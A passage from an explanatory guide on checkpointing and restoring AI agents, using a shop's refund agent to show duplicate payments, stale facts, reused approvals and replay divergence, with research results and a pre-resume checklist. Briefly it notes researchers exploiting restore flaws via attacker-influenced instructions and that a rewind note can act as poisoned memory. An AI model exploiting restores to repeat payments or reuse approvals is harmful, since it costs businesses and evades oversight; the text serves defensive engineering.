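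- **Missing state.** The agent corrects a price list in a temporary folder and records that it has checked the list. After a crash, the framework restores that record, but the folder comes back from a template with the old prices. The agent publishes a list that nobody has checked.
- **Mismatched state.** The agent fixes a fault in the refund software and tests it successfully. A restore brings back the conversation from after the test and the files from before the fix, so the agent installs the faulty version.
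- **Changed external facts.** The checkpoint contains a list of employees who receive the weekly sales report. One of them has since left the company, and the resumed agent sends her the report anyway.
- **A different outcome on replay.** Before publishing new product pages, the agent checks a random sample of them and finds an error. It crashes before saving the result. The second time it draws a different sample, finds nothing and publishes the pages.
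- **Forgotten external effects.** The agent asks a cloud supplier for a new access key and crashes before recording the key's number. After the restore it asks for another. The first key still works, but nobody knows to cancel it.

Repeated restores make the replay problem worse. If a random check finds an existing error 80% of the time, the chance that it misses the error at least once in five runs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A team that keeps restoring until the task succeeds will therefore probably publish the bad pages.

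### How often the five conditions occur

Wu, Li and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. The tasks came from two collections of command-line, database and simulated household work. In each run, they used the system's own recovery function to restore one randomly chosen checkpoint, and checked for the five conditions. The table combines their results for the two collections.

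| System | Missing state | Mismatched state | Changed facts | Different outcome | Forgotten effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All runs | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2% |

E2B had no missing or mismatched state because it saves disk and memory together. Cline and Hermes had both problems. Unlike the frameworks, they save files, but they can restore those files to a different point in time than the conversation. Even with E2B, half the runs diverged in ways that mattered when replayed.

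These rates measure hazards, most of which need not lead to harm. The researchers used a broad test, counting any difference that could make the task fail or change its outcome. But the hazards can be serious. The researchers tried to exploit 30 of the confirmed cases, assuming an attacker who could influence the agent's instructions, and succeeded in all 30.

The table doesn't rank the systems fairly, because they save at different times. For example, the researchers took an E2B snapshot after every tool call, while CrewAI's checkpoint was saved at the start of the task, before the agent had relied on any outside facts. The low rate of forgotten effects is also weak evidence about the shop, because few of the test tasks did anything lasting through an outside service, whereas the shop's agent pays refunds all day.

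### One refund, with and without an identifier

Suppose a manager approves a €150 refund for order 9034.

1. At 14:00:00 the framework saves a checkpoint in which the refund is approved but not yet sent.
2. At 14:00:05 the agent sends the request, and the payment provider pays the customer.
3. At 14:00:06 the agent crashes, before the framework has saved the result.
4. At 14:02 the framework restores the 14:00 checkpoint. The refund is still due there, so the agent sends it again.

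An operation identifier, the unique reference recommended earlier for payment requests, can let the provider recognise the repeated request and return the first result without paying again. Whether this helps depends on when the shop creates the identifier.

| Identifier | First request | Request after the restore | Customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | €300 |
| Created when the agent sends the request | 7f3a | c21e | €300 |
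| Created before the checkpoint and saved in it | refund-9034-1 | refund-9034-1 | €150 |

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the case in the middle row. The simulated bank rejected repeated identifiers, but the restored agent generated a new one each time. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without a restore did. Ordinary retry methods assume a program will send exactly the same request again, but a language model may word its request differently or choose new values, even on settings meant to make its output repeatable.

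The shop's ordinary software should therefore build the identifier from the order number and the refund's number within that order, and save it before the agent can send anything. A second legitimate refund on the same order would have the identifier refund-9034-2.

Identifiers work only if the provider supports them, and many email services don't. A provider may also delete old identifiers after a day or so, which leaves a checkpoint restored a week later unprotected. If the agent decides on €120 the second time instead of €150, the provider may reject the request or return the €150 result, and a person then has to resolve the mismatch.

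Changing the order of paying and saving doesn't solve the problem. If the agent pays a refund before the framework records it, a crash in between can cause a second payment. If the framework records the refund as paid first, a crash can leave the customer with nothing. Wu, Li and colleagues tested both orders on 96 tasks involving payments, messages and changes to online resources, with a crash between the two operations each time. Acting first led to a repeated action in 90 cases, and saving first led to a skipped one in 93. These rates are high because the researchers deliberately timed every crash this way, so they don't measure how often an agent will crash at that moment.

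### An action log that survives the restore

A separate log of external actions helps with services that don't recognise identifiers. The shop's software writes one entry before each action and another after it, in a place that a restore doesn't touch and the agent can't edit:

```
14:00:05  refund-9034-1  order 9034, 150 euros  started
14:00:06  refund-9034-1  provider ref. 55120    done
```

After a restore, the software checks the log before it lets the agent act. If the log lists the refund as done, the software gives the agent the recorded result instead of paying again. If the log has only the first entry, the crash happened before the second was written, and the log doesn't show whether the payment went through. The software or an employee then has to ask the provider. If the provider can't tell them, it remains unknown whether the refund was paid.

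The comparison is harder when the agent words its second request differently. Zheng and colleagues propose having a language model compare the two requests. If they match in substance, the agent gets the old result. If the recipient or another important detail has changed, the software blocks the request until somebody confirms that it is a new action. Zheng and colleagues haven't built this system, and they acknowledge that the model could misjudge a request or be fooled by an attacker. For a small set of actions such as refunds, a fixed rule that compares order number and amount is probably safer.

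Crab also supplies saved responses so that a restored agent doesn't repeat finished actions, according to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a paper on what a workflow system should guarantee when it resumes. But when Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks, they found none that ensures each tool call takes effect exactly once. Users had reported repeated emails in CrewAI and repeated card charges in n8n, a workflow tool. Google warns in the documentation for its agent framework that rewinding can't undo external effects.

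### Checking facts and approvals again

A refund that was right at 14:00 may be wrong at 15:00, and neither an identifier nor a log prevents that mistake. The software has to check the facts behind the decision again, such as whether the customer has already returned to the shop for an exchange. Wu, Li and colleagues found no system that rechecks everything a checkpoint depends on. Developers have to decide which facts matter for each action.

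Vague wording in the saved conversation makes this harder. The researchers found 1,357 expressions in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on the situation, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. An agent that saved "refunds allowed until 30 days from now" on 1 April will apply a later deadline if it resumes on 10 April, so it should save the date, 1 May. It should also identify the specific customer or price list instead of saving "the current customer" or "the latest price list". Saving the agreed plan and the conditions for success also makes the agent less likely to act differently on replay.

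If the agent used a single-use approval after the checkpoint, that approval looks unused to the restored agent. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, a service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again in both attempts. A service that kept its own list of used approvals refused every reuse. The shop should keep that list outside the agent, and each approval should name the order and the amount so that the agent can't apply it to another refund.

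### AgentRewind and the value of restoring everything together

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent decide when to return to an earlier checkpoint. The system saves the conversation and the working folder each time the model makes a decision. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses a checkpoint and writes a note about what it tried and why that failed. The system then restores both the conversation and the files to that checkpoint and adds the note. It reuses logged responses and tool results instead of repeating the actions that led up to the checkpoint.

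The researchers tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that a program checked in order. After each failed attempt, the agent learned which requirement it had missed first.

| What the agent did after a failure | Tasks solved, GPT-5.4 | Tasks solved, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on from where it was | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Carried on, with another model vetting every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
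| Started again with notes on its failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Rewound with AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and leave six deliberately damaged files unchanged. It ran a command with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six. An agent that continued after the mistake recreated the files, but not exactly. An agent that kept starting over lost its repairs each time and failed 26 times. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the command, kept its repairs and finished the task.

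The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks made by other researchers. The success rate there rose from 78.7% to 83.1%, a gain of four tasks. With GPT-5.4 mini, the advantage over starting again (51.2% against 43.1%) could also be due to chance.

A partial restore can be worse than none. In tests with GPT-5.4 that switched off parts of the system, agents solved only 43.9% of the tasks when the conversation was restored but the files were left as they were, compared with 62.2% for agents that never went back at all. Restoring the files but keeping the later conversation raised this to 65.9%. Leaving out the note reduced success to 51.2%, presumably because the agent made the same mistake again. The note can also carry a false conclusion into the restored conversation, so staff should treat it like any other agent memory that may be poisoned.

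Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on time, steps or tokens, and they don't report how much of each, or how much storage, the rewinding used. The system restores only the working folder. It doesn't reverse network requests or restore outside services and programs running elsewhere. If the folder is itself a Git repository, the repository's history stays as the agent left it.

### What it costs to save the whole machine

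Saving disk and memory after every turn is slow when many agents share a computer. In tests by Wu, Chang and colleagues, this made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long with 96 sandboxes on one machine. Their system, Crab, tracks which files and programs change during each turn and saves only what is needed for recovery. More than three quarters of turns, such as those that only read a file, changed nothing worth saving. Crab saves while the agent waits for the model's next response. It recovered correctly in all their tests, and tasks with one crash took at most 1.9% longer than uninterrupted ones.

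*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) made the saving itself faster. From one step to the next, the agents in the study changed about 12% of the memory in use and 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox freezes the current files and writes later changes to a new layer, so it can restore earlier files by switching layers. To save memory state, it keeps a frozen copy of the running program, and to restore that state, it starts a new copy from the frozen one. It pairs each file layer with the matching frozen copy and switches the files before the program resumes.

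| System | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| E2B, on the researchers' own machines | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| DeltaBox, if it has discarded the frozen program | | 9.29 ms |

The tests used agents that repair software by trying many approaches and undoing the bad ones, with about 26 saves and 28 restores per task. At these speeds, E2B adds roughly 40 seconds of waiting per task. DeltaBox adds about a twentieth of a second, because it also saves while the model is responding. The difference matters to a company that trains agents or runs thousands of such searches, but the shop, which might restore its agent once a month, would hardly notice it.

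Other recent tools offer similar functions. *Planarian* (2026) pairs a checkpoint of running programs with a snapshot of the file system. StateFork lets developers add branching to an existing framework and compare checkpointing methods on the same task, according to DAPLab's *statefork give agents a rewind button* (2026). According to the UK AI Security Institute's documentation, its model-testing software, Inspect, can save a checkpoint every few turns and continue from the last complete one when a test crashes, but only if the agent was written to support this.

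### Before the agent resumes

Staff can restore the shop's agent with its payment and email tools switched off and make these checks before switching them on.

1. The old agent has stopped, its access no longer works, and only one new copy will start.
2. The checkpoint dates from before the mistake or attack that led to the restore.
3. The conversation, files and running programs come from the same moment. Staff compare their times and hashes, and restore any part the checkpoint left out from a matching backup.
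4. The log accounts for every external action since the checkpoint. Staff have asked the provider about any entry without a result and told the agent what it has already done.
5. Prices, policies, recipients and permissions are still correct, and each tool points to the right account. A tool that was using a test account at 14:00 may be connected to the real one by 15:00.
6. The agent holds no used or expired approvals. A manager has renewed any that it still needs.
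7. Tests that the agent relies on pass again on the restored files.
8. The agent lists its next few actions without carrying them out, and an employee compares them with the log. If the list includes a refund for order 9034, the agent isn't ready to resume.
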